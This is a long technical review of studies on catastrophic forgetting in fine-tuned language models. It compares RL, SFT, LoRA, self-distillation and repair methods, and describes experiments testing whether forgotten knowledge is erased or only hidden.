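A curve based on this KL measurement accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image network, which allowed many more tests, it accounted for 96%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. The highest figure was for distance weighted by Fisher information, the distance that elastic weight consolidation penalises. The KL measurement is also practical because it requires no data from the old tasks.

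The image network shows why RL tends to stay close to the original model. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and it could answer with any even digit for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives a probability of 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to "9". If RL removes the wrong answer, "9", and keeps the others in proportion, "4" rises to 75% and "8" to 25%. Training on examples that label every even digit "8" would instead move all the probability to "8". Both networks would be perfectly accurate, but the divergence from the original, KL(π ‖ π₀), would be 0.22 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

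Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that this kind of RL converges to the correct solution with the smallest such divergence. The proof uses the opposite direction of divergence from their best predictor of forgetting, but the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the image network (93% and 96%).

A good predictor may not be a cause, so they also changed the training answers while keeping the method the same. For the image task, they calculated the correct labels that would change the network least. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers generated by an RL-trained model matched RL. SFT can therefore cause as little forgetting as RL if the answers are close to what the model would already produce.

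Unlike SFT, RL also makes wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference affects forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model on chemistry with four methods. Two used on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained, and two used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method used only correct answers, and the other used wrong ones too. Both on-policy methods preserved old abilities much better than the other two, while training on wrong answers made little difference.

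SimPO, a relative of DPO and one of the two methods that used outside answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This seems to conflict with CapTrack, where DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT. The difference may be because DPO's loss, unlike SimPO's, compares the model with its starting version.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion using four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks, mathematics and safety. RL again caused the least forgetting. Removing RL's explicit penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

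In one of their experiments, "Self-SFT", each model learned to imitate its own correct answers, generated before training began. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the target closest to the original model, yet Self-SFT caused much more forgetting than RL for a similar gain. This is probably because the model changes at every step while its training data stay the same, and repeated training on a fixed sample can push the model well past its original proportions of answers. Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. This takes much less computation than generating them at every step, as RL does.

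The learning rate explains some of SFT's disadvantage. Chen and colleagues usually ran SFT at a rate of 0.0001, 100 times the low rate in the medical experiment. When they cut the rate to a tenth of that for Self-SFT, the model forgot less but could not match RL on the new task, even with ten passes instead of two.

It is surprising that RL preserves more, because imitation has to spread probability over every answer in its data, while RL can concentrate on a few. Chen and colleagues examined this using bell curves in place of a language model. When a single curve had to cover both old and new answers, RL forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old answers against 0.64 for imitation. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another free to move, imitation lost 0.12 and RL lost almost nothing, because RL could move the free curve to the new answers, while imitation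 also drew probability away from the old ones. They argue that real language models are more like the second case, although two curves are a very crude approximation of a language model.

RL needs a way to score answers, but many tasks have only examples. *Self-distillation fine-tuning*, introduced in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), creates on-policy data from examples alone. One copy of the model, the student, is given only the question and generates an answer. Another copy, the teacher, is given the question and an example solution. Training brings the student's predictions on its own answer closer to the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are slowly moved toward the student's. The model therefore learns from the example without having to copy its wording. Its average score on six tests of earlier abilities was 64.5% after training on one new skill and 65.4% after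 training on each of two others, which suggests that none of the three caused much forgetting.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why self-distillation causes less forgetting than SFT, using a simplified model in which reasoning follows paths through a graph. Self-distillation changes only a few points on the graph, so the model can keep its earlier solutions. SFT trains the model to follow the teacher's whole path, and as training continues, the probability of old correct paths that conflict with it goes to zero.

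On-policy data reduce forgetting but do not always prevent it. Phan and colleagues' reasoning models, for example, became worse at locating objects after RL. Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain how a larger divergence on the new task damages unrelated abilities, and they did not test the relationship in the largest models.

### The dispute over LoRA

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 LoRA trains two matrices with a total of 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original number. Many developers use LoRA to save memory, and some hope it will also limit forgetting.

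Early evidence suggested that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that after training on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on their measure of earlier abilities, while a LoRA model scored 0.617. After instruction tuning on code, the scores were 0.414 for full fine-tuning and 0.509 for LoRA. In mathematics, LoRA's advantage almost disappeared, with scores of 0.613 against 0.616 after the longer training and 0.559 against 0.567 after instruction tuning.

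*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both methods fitted the new data equally well, which suggests that LoRA doesn't preserve more only because it learns less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA models forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones.

Marek and colleagues found that LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, the opposite of Biderman and colleagues' result. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics until it stopped improving. The model also learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

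The two experiments differed in several ways. Biderman and colleagues trained on up to 2,000 times as much new text as Marek and colleagues, who measured forgetting by how well the model still predicted its pretraining text. Marek and colleagues also used the same low learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. This may be the most important difference, because full fine-tuning causes little forgetting at low rates.

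Lin and colleagues' medical results support this explanation because they show both patterns. At the low rate, Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA scored far below the fully fine-tuned model in medicine (12.6% against 49.5%) and slightly below it in general ability (58.3% against 62.0%), much as Marek and colleagues found. At the high rate, LoRA still learned much less medicine, but its general score was far higher (56.7% against 33.4%), as Biderman and colleagues would predict. Qwen3-4B showed the same reversal. LoRA's general scores hardly changed between the two rates, so which method kept more general ability depended mainly on how much was lost in full fine-tuning.

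Those rates were too low for LoRA to learn the task properly. When it does learn, it can forget nearly as much as full fine-tuning. In the Galician experiment, LoRA won 90.5% of comparisons but lost an average of 13.4 points on the general tests, compared with 14.3 for full fine-tuning. Its instruction-following score fell by 45.6 points, while full fine-tuning's fell by 25.1. LoRA trains fewer weights, but the model's behaviour can still change a lot because those weights can affect its response to any input, including the kinds it handled before fine-tuning.

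LoRA can be combined with other methods of reducing forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation. The combination preserved about 4 percentage points more accuracy on earlier tasks than LoRA alone.

Losses can also build up over several rounds of training. *GAIN* (2026) reports that LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0003 caused almost no forgetting after training on a single subject. After eight subjects in sequence, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, had risen by an average of 10.2% on what it had learned earlier. A company that tests its settings on only one round could therefore miss most of the damage from repeated updates.

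## Experiments on whether forgotten knowledge is erased or hidden

To find out whether a model has lost a fact or can no longer reach it, researchers mainly use four tests:

- They change the prompt and leave the weights alone.
- They train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the right answer from the model's internal states.
- They retrain the model briefly on some of the old material and test it on the rest.
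- They remove part of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights.

All four tests are better at showing that knowledge survived than that it is gone. If a test recovers an old fact without supplying it, the model still held that fact in some form, but a failed test doesn't prove the fact is gone, because a better prompt or probe might have succeeded. A test can also supply the knowledge it is meant to detect, so researchers also need to run it on a model that never had that knowledge.

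### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a lost ability reappears under a new prompt, it must depend on something the weights still hold. When Harmon and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt for their code models, most of the apparent forgetting disappeared.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) offered a general explanation of forgetting in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They argue that a language model implicitly infers which task each prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. For example, a base model might give odds of 7 to 3 that a prompt calls for continuing a pattern rather than following an instruction. If fine-tuning on instructions made the instruction reading 20 times likelier, the odds would become 7 to 60.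 The model would then continue the pattern only about 10% of the time, even though it could do so as well as before. Rewording the prompt to make the instruction reading 50 times less likely would change the odds to 7 to 1.2, and the model would continue the pattern about 85% of the time.

To test whether fine-tuning hides knowledge rather than erasing it, Kotha and colleagues translated prompts into other languages, since most fine-tuning data are in English. This recovered some lost abilities. *HyperRepair* (2026) groups their explanation with Zheng and colleagues' idea of task alignment, because both attribute some declines to how a model accesses knowledge it still has.

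Worked examples make a prompt-based test harder to interpret because a capable model can learn a simple new task from them. Examples used in a test for old knowledge should show the format without revealing the answers.

### Reading the internal states

To build a probe, researchers freeze the network, run examples from the old task through it and record the numbers in one of its layers. They then train a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the right labels from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds where the network's own output fails, that layer still contains information about the old task.

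Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) popularised this approach with image classifiers in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. They point out that if new training only shuffled the order of the features entering the output layer, the network would fail completely at the old task, even though the features would be as informative as before. They therefore measured "representation forgetting", which is how much a probe's accuracy on the old task falls between the end of training on that task and the end of later training.

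In one experiment, a network learned to classify some kinds of images and then others. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 85% to about 64%, but a probe of its last block lost only 5.7 points. The earliest blocks became slightly more useful for the old task. On a sequence of ten tasks, accuracy on the first fell from 82% to 21%, while a probe at the end still scored 65%. A network four times as wide also ended at 21%, but its probe scored 70.5%, a benefit of the extra width that the outputs alone didn't show.

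The probe's score overstates how much the network remembers, because the probe trains on labelled examples of the old task and can learn some of it from general-purpose features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a probe recognised one category of image 98% of the time in an ordinary network and 45% of the time in a network trained without that category. Only the part of a score above such a baseline is evidence of memory.

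The results can look much worse against a baseline of this kind. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeats an experiment by Hess and colleagues, who probed a network for its fifth task before, during and after training on it. Once the network moved on to later tasks, the probe's accuracy quickly fell back to its level from before the fifth task, so a linear probe could detect almost nothing that the network had gained from training on that task. Davari and colleagues compared their probes with the score just after training on the old task, so much of their 65% may also come from the other nine tasks.

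Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a fall in the network's own accuracy "shallow" forgetting and a fall in the probe's accuracy "deep" forgetting. Replaying a small number of old images prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting shrank slowly as they replayed more and disappeared only when they replayed nearly all the old data. They argue that shallow forgetting persists because many different boundaries between categories fit a few stored images perfectly, and most of those boundaries misclassify other images from the same categories. Pretrained networks showed hardly any deep forgetting, even with very little replay.

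Without replay, the surviving information is fragile. In their theory of long training, the average signal from an old category ends up entirely in directions that the current classifier does not use. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, then reduces that signal by a constant factor:

signal after t steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × original signal

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. In one of their set-ups, η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, so the signal would halve about every 69,000 steps. Hidden knowledge can therefore fade even when nothing in the new data contradicts it. However, the theory describes the end of long training, not the early steps in which most forgetting begins. Lanzillotta and colleagues also tested it only on image classifiers.

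A successful probe also doesn't show that the network can use the information. For example, a probe might tell from a language model's internal states whether a person was born in Paris or Rome, even though no prompt gets the model to name either city.

### Retraining on half of the old facts

Retraining tests whether the network can use the surviving information. As early as 1987, Hinton and Plaut found that rehearsing some forgotten associations in a small network could restore others, as Palit and colleagues note. It is difficult to ensure that the rehearsed items do not teach the tested ones.

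Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They pretrained a model from random weights on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. Finally, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

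They then retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model without the facts should score close to zero. After this retraining, the model from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the model from the final step, 62,500, scored 96%. The scoring was also stricter than in the original measurement because it required the whole answer, not just the first token.

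This is very good evidence that most of the old facts survived the new training. It does not show that they can be recovered with little data, since the recovery used half of the old data and a developer may have kept far less. The result also comes from only one kind of fact and a very low learning rate, 0.000005.

The weight changes fit the idea of lost task alignment. The first 150 steps of the new training moved the weights in nearly the same set of directions as the earlier question-answering training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved them in quite different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first. When Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom layers during the new training, accuracy on the old questions ended at 44%, compared with 11% without freezing and at most 22% with the other methods they tried. Even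 with freezing, much of the surviving knowledge remained inaccessible.

Their experiment on safety training is less conclusive. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient assistant, and its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. But refusing is a single general habit, unlike recalling a birthday, so ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch. Training a model without prior safety training on the same ten refusals would show how much of the recovery came from memory.

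### Forgotten facts that return by themselves

Palit and colleagues, whose model recovered some old facts without seeing them again, controlled which answers the new invented biographies shared with the old ones. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace, into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. A small language model first learned facts about 2,000 people in each group, then trained only on 500 new people.

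Recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily when the new people's answers came from both halves. When they came only from B's half, recall of B hardly changed at first, but recall of A did. It fell to 53% after 30 steps, returned to 93% and then slowly declined to 75%. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion.

Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the right answer above every other answer in A's half for 97% of the A facts. Suppose the right answer, Boston, has a score of 5, the next-best answer in the same half has 3, and the best answer in the other half has 2. If training adds 4 to every answer in the other half, the best answer there rises to 6 and the model no longer names Boston, but Boston still scores higher than every other city in its own half.

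To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory that maps a key (what the question is about) to a value (the answer). Each key is a list of 128 numbers, which they construct as

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The vector μ is the same for every fact, and eᵢ is a random vector specific to fact i. In a language model, the shared part might come from the wording "The hometown of ... is ...", and the individual part from the person's name. Random vectors in 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so α sets the approximate overlap between any two keys.

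A first set of weights, W₁, turns the key k into a hidden state, h = W₁k. A normalisation step rescales every hidden state to the same length, as normalisation layers in language models do. A second set of weights, W₂, turns the rescaled state into a score for each possible answer.

Training on a new fact b changes W₁, and so also moves the hidden states of old facts. The movement of old fact a is

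rate of change of h_a = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where n is the number of new facts, δ_b gives the slope of new fact b's loss with respect to its hidden state, and δ̄ is the average of these slopes. The approximation replaces every overlap between keys with α. It contains nothing specific to a, so all the old hidden states move together.

This common shift is large only if the new facts push the model in similar directions. They do when all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, because every new fact then raises the probability of that half. Those answers become more probable than the correct answers to the A facts, although the differences between the A facts hardly change. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes mostly cancel. If α is zero, there is no common shift.

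Normalisation explains the recovery. Think of a new fact's hidden state as having a shared part of length s, which comes from the common shift, and an individual part of length σ, which identifies the fact. Since normalisation fixes the total length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual one. With s equal to σ, the individual part has 71% of its full strength, and with s twice as large it has 45%. Palit and colleagues derive how s changes:

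ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions. The margin γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_sh is larger than sγ_ind and shrinks when it is smaller.

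At the start, the shared direction helps by moving predictions to the correct half, so γ_sh is positive. The individual parts point confidently to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative, and weakening them also helps. Both terms make the shift grow. Once the predictions are in the correct half, γ_sh falls to about zero, because the shared direction does not distinguish between the answers within it. The model must then learn each new fact individually. After that, γ_ind becomes positive, the large shared part interferes with the right answers, and training reduces the shared part. The old facts then become readable again.

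All three ingredients were necessary in simulations. With less shared structure in the keys, or with new answers spread over the whole vocabulary, forgetting was only gradual. Without normalisation, the old facts collapsed and never returned, because the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to reverse the shift.

Recovery is incomplete because the force that withdraws the shift fades as the model's errors on the new facts disappear, and because W₂ keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Each new fact also disturbs each old one slightly, because the individual parts of their keys overlap by chance. These disturbances differ from fact to fact and build up because nothing reverses them. This causes the slow erosion, which is closer to real erasure. When the simulated memory got an old A fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as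 often as the answer of a random new fact.

Old facts still erode when the early collapse is prevented. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared part of the change throughout training, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the memory recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without blocking. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A developer who sees a method prevent the early drop could therefore overestimate how much the method will preserve over a long training run.

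The small language model behaved the same way. Subtracting the average change in the scores of the A facts raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. That point ranged from step 20 to step 56 depending on the learning rate and batch size, but it always came when the model had learned between 23% and 33% of the new facts. Halving the learning rate made the collapse shallow, so some of the forgetting that other researchers attribute to high learning rates may also be reversible.

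### Removing one direction of the weight change

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model pretrained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts about real people, companies and places, of which the model recalled 87%. In separate runs, they trained it on two kinds of new facts whose answers never began with the same token as a tracked old answer:

- Facts about invented people, with randomly assigned employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages. The names gave no clue to the answers.
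- Facts about real products and their manufacturers that the model did not know. Here the subject did give a clue, since the maker of a car model is probably a car company.

Recall first rose to about 93% in both runs, because the new documents made the model more likely to give some answer to a question rather than continue the text in another way. With the invented people, recall then fell to 28% at step 80, when the model had learned at most a few of the new facts, before partly recovering and later gradually declining. With the real products, recall also fell but never recovered, even after the model had learned every new fact. The theory predicts this difference, because the shared direction still helps the model choose between manufacturers, so training does not reverse the shift.

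To check whether the old facts had survived, Palit and colleagues removed part of the change in the weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original from the fine-tuned version, which gave the total change, ΔW. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits such a matrix into simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each piece has a size, σ, and responds to one direction of input, v, by writing along one direction of output, u. If all the new facts produce the same shift, that shift should dominate the first piece while the shift is growing. Palit and colleagues removed only that piece from 112 matrices. As a control, they instead removed a random piece of the same size. The table gives recall as percentages.

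| New facts | Step | Old facts, after fine-tuning | Old facts, top piece removed | Old facts, random piece removed | New facts, after fine-tuning | New facts, top piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

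Removing the top piece restored most of the lost facts in both runs, including facts that further training on the products had not brought back. The removed pieces typically made up about 15% of the total change, measured by the sum of squares.

The edit also removed some of the new learning, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing models that had learned the same share of the new facts. In the product run, the edited model recalled 66% of the new facts and 79% of the old ones. When ordinary training had reached the same 66%, the model still recalled 72% of the old facts. The edit therefore beat stopping early by 7 points, much less than its 24-point improvement over the fully trained model.

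A removal test uses the original weights, so subtracting the whole fine-tuning change would restore every old fact, even if training had erased it. The test is therefore informative only when the removed part is small and removing a random part of the same size doesn't restore the facts. Even then, it shows that most of the change was harmless to the old facts, but not that anyone could recover them from the fine-tuned model alone. The rankings within A's half are better evidence that someone could, because they come from the fine-tuned model's own output.

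Palit and colleagues describe their minimal model as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker with real data, although they think the collapse may be more general. They tested only one pretrained model, and their two kinds of new facts differed in ways other than whether the subjects gave clues. Ordinary fine-tuning data may also not meet the conditions. When the new answers came from the same range as the old ones, the small language model showed only slow, steady forgetting, mostly of the kind that does not reverse.

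### Whether the results extend to skills

Facts suit these tests because retraining a model on half of a list of birthdays doesn't teach it the other half, so correct answers on the other half are evidence that it had retained them. If a model is retrained on half of a set of French sentences, a good score on the rest is only weak evidence that it had retained French, because it could have learned the language during retraining. The test then needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on French before.

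In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) present some evidence that skills can also survive fine-tuning. They took small models that could count how often a given letter appears in a string and fine-tuned them to count a different letter. If the training strings always contain exactly three more b's than a's, a model that can count a's can get the number of b's by adding three. They call such an added step a "wrapper" around the old skill. They could often bring the old skill back by removing a few weights or neurons, and a linear probe could still read the old answers. Further training on some of the pretraining data revived the skill within a few steps. They fine-tuned at learning rates well below those of pretraining, so the results may not hold at higher rates.

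Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long such a hidden skill lasts. They trained a model on an artificial language with four levels of grammar, in which every symbol could expand in six equivalent ways, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six. The model soon stopped producing the other three, but for a long time afterwards, when they appeared earlier in a sequence, it still used them correctly to predict what came next.

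They confirmed this with a probe that avoided the usual weakness of probes, which is that they can learn the tested ability themselves. They trained it only on sequences that followed the three remaining rules, then tested it on the deleted ones. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% until fine-tuning had continued for orders of magnitude longer than was needed to suppress the behaviour.

The time it took to suppress the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. This is the pattern expected from a steady push in one direction, which moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt after t steps. The time it took to erase the internal knowledge was proportional to 1/η², as expected from random fluctuations, which partly cancel and move the weights only about η√t. Halving the learning rate would therefore make suppression take twice as long and erasure four times as long.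 Weight decay sped up the erasure, as in Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, and a pull towards the original weights delayed or prevented it.

These experiments also show that prompt tests, which judge a model by its output, can mislead. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence that contained deleted rules, it almost always completed the second half with the remaining rules. A prompt test would have suggested that the model had lost the deleted rules, although it needed them to interpret the first half.

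Retraining results were also mixed. After the rules had disappeared from the output but before the internal knowledge faded, the model relearned the three higher levels of grammar faster than a new model learned them. It relearned the lowest level more slowly, because it first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also took longer and longer while the probe's accuracy was still near 100%, so slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge was erased.

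With real languages, the hidden phase was much shorter. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on text that mixed English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training. Its internal handling of French began to deteriorate after about 100 steps, which covered only 0.1% as much text as pretraining. Renewed training on both languages restored French immediately if it began before that point, but much more slowly if it began later. An English and Turkish model gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on how much the two languages have in common.

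In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 96% of the facts survived 62,500 steps, but the French experiment used a learning rate 12 times as high. If the 1/η² pattern applied to both, that difference alone would make the internal knowledge fade 144 times as fast in the French experiment. Comparing the two therefore does not establish that facts last longer than skills.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on particular formatting habits, such as one style of indentation, and found a similar gap between the two kinds of loss only in some cases. In all these experiments, the new data were a narrower selection of what the model already knew. When they instead replaced one level of the artificial grammar with new rules, the model adapted quickly at first and then slowly relearned the levels that depended on the change, but they could not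 tell from their measurements whether it had completely lost the old rules.

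## Experiments on recovery through further training

An ability that survives only inside a model's weights is of little use until something brings it back into the model's answers. The usual remedy is more training. Researchers use the word "recovery" for three different results, and each needs its own control:

- Faster relearning. A model trains on the lost task again and reaches its old score sooner than a model that never had the ability. The two models should be alike in everything else, because a model that has learned related tasks in the meantime may learn quickly for that reason alone.
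- Return of untrained items. A model retrains on some of the old material and also improves on the rest, as in the biography experiments. The control is a model that never learned any of the material and trains on the same part of it. Whatever that model gains on the rest is generalisation, not memory.
- Return after unrelated training. A model trains on something else and its old score rises. Giving the same training to a model that lacks the old ability would show whether the new data teach it.

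Most studies of practical models lack these controls and compare only the original, damaged and repaired versions of one model. That comparison is enough for a developer who only wants to restore the old score, but without the controls it is hard to predict whether the same repair would restore an ability that its training data do not cover.

### Early experiments with small networks

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 random pairings, each linking one list of ten binary digits to another. They then trained it on five new pairings alone, which "blurred" its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairings, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten and tested the other 90.

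The pairings were random, so ten of them contained no information about the rest. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that a network spreads each pairing over many weights. Retraining on some pairings pushes all the weights back towards their earlier values, which also improves recall of the others.

They worked out the size of this effect for a very simple network, which multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose that it has learned two items whose inputs lie at an angle θ to each other, and that noise then moves its weights in a random direction. If the angle is less than 90°, a small step of retraining on one item helps the other whenever the noise has made both answers too high or both too low, and hurts it otherwise. The noise shifts both answers the same way with probability 1 − θ/π, so the average effect is

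average transfer = cos θ × (1 − 2θ/π)

A value of 1 would mean that the step helps the second item as much as retraining on that item would. The transfer is zero at a right angle. Random lists of zeros and ones are typically about 60° apart, which gives a transfer of one sixth. Each contribution is small, but those of 50 retrained items can add up.

This argument assumes random damage, but fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that depend on its data, so the transfer could be larger or smaller. If most of the damage is one shift that many old items share, as Palit and colleagues found for some facts, retraining on a few of those items should undo the shift for all of them.

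Pushing the weights back undoes later learning, so Hinton and Plaut also had to deal with the damage to the new pairings. They gave each connection two weights, a slow one and a fast one that shrank by 1% after every update. Rehearsing the old pairings mainly changed the fast weights, which temporarily cancelled the effect of the new pairings. When the fast weights faded, the new pairings returned. The network could therefore switch between old and new knowledge, but it did not have both at once.

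In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998), Atkins and Murre argued that earlier explanations had not properly separated recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. In networks with a hidden layer, they found recovery without generalisation. Recovery was greater when the weights had moved further back towards the values they held after the original learning.

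Harvey and Stone reported in *Unicycling helps your French* (1996) that training a network on a new, unrelated set of associations usually improved its imperfect recall of an old set. They attributed this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, so they did not expect it to depend on the type of network.

### Preference training after SFT

Thede and colleagues tested whether DPO could repair the damage from SFT. After SFT on legal data, the Llama models were 13.5% worse at following instructions than the originals. A further stage of DPO reduced this loss to 1.7% and raised the models' coverage of the relevant information from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it.

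Other abilities recovered less fully. SFT had lowered scores for keeping to earlier instructions and commitments in longer conversations by 16.6% in Llama and 10.2% in Gemma, and notable deficits remained after DPO. Mathematics partly recovered, but the results for code were less consistent.

The DPO stage used about twice as many examples as SFT, most of them general, so it may have retaught the models to follow instructions rather than restored access to a skill they still had. Coverage rose above its original level, so part of the gain must come from new learning or a new habit, such as giving longer answers.

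Direct preference optimization (DPO) did not erase what the models had learned about law. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 9.6% above the original model on LegalBench after supervised fine-tuning and 18.9% above it after DPO. The 70-billion-parameter version showed no gain after supervised fine-tuning and a 4.0% gain after DPO.

The medical results were much more uneven. During DPO, the smaller Llama's score on a test of distinguishing causation from correlation fell from 17.5% above the original model's to 49.2% below it. But an AI judge preferred its answers to health questions over the original model's 86.5% of the time after DPO, up from 8.9% after SFT. The DPO data included preferences about medical advice, so this stage trained the models directly for the health-question test. A developer who checked only the quality of advice would have missed the decline in distinguishing causation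 from correlation.

### The original model as a teacher

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a way to repair a fine-tuned model using its own earlier checkpoint. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% general chat, with chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself. The fine-tuning taught the model about the company but made it worse at following instructions.

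To repair it, Thinking Machines had the fine-tuned model answer prompts from Tülu 3, which have nothing to do with the company. The original Qwen3-8B acted as the teacher and assigned a probability to every token in those answers. Each token x then earned a reward:

reward = log p_teacher(x) − log p_student(x)

If the fine-tuned model gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The average reward is the negative KL divergence between the two models, so it is highest when the fine-tuned model behaves exactly as the original did on these prompts. The scores are percentages.

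| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents alone | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents | 36 | 79 |
| 70% documents, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points. The model's score on company knowledge also rose by five points, although this stage used no company documents. The model may have become better at answering questions about what it already knew. The table does not include any attempt to repair the model that trained on documents alone and lost 40 points, so the result shows recovery only from mild damage.

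Because the teacher still has the lost skill, distillation can teach the skill again as well as uncover it, so a quick repair is not good evidence that the skill was hidden. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model on mathematics with RL, which took 70 steps to reach a certain score. It then used the trained model to teach a copy of the original base model, which reached the same score in fewer than ten steps.

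Thinking Machines found that training Qwen3-32B on its own saved answers, a seemingly simpler alternative to distillation, made its instruction following worse at every practical learning rate. As in the earlier Self-SFT experiment, the saved answers no longer quite match what the model would write once training has changed it. In distillation, the model keeps writing new answers, and the fixed teacher corrects any drift.

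Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) compares this repair to how GLM-5's developers dealt with abilities lost across successive stages of RL. The method requires a saved copy of the original model, which any company that adapts an open model already has.

### Abilities that return during another task

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, found that lost abilities could recover without a teacher or any old data. They trained models that process images and text on five tasks in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about pathology images, reading text in images and telling the time from clocks. After each task, they gave the models eight general tests. The table shows the average scores when all the weights were trained.

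| Model | Original | Birds | Counting | Pathology | Reading text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 76.4 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 65.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 59.8 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 52.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.9 | 70.0 | 15.3 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 60.4 |

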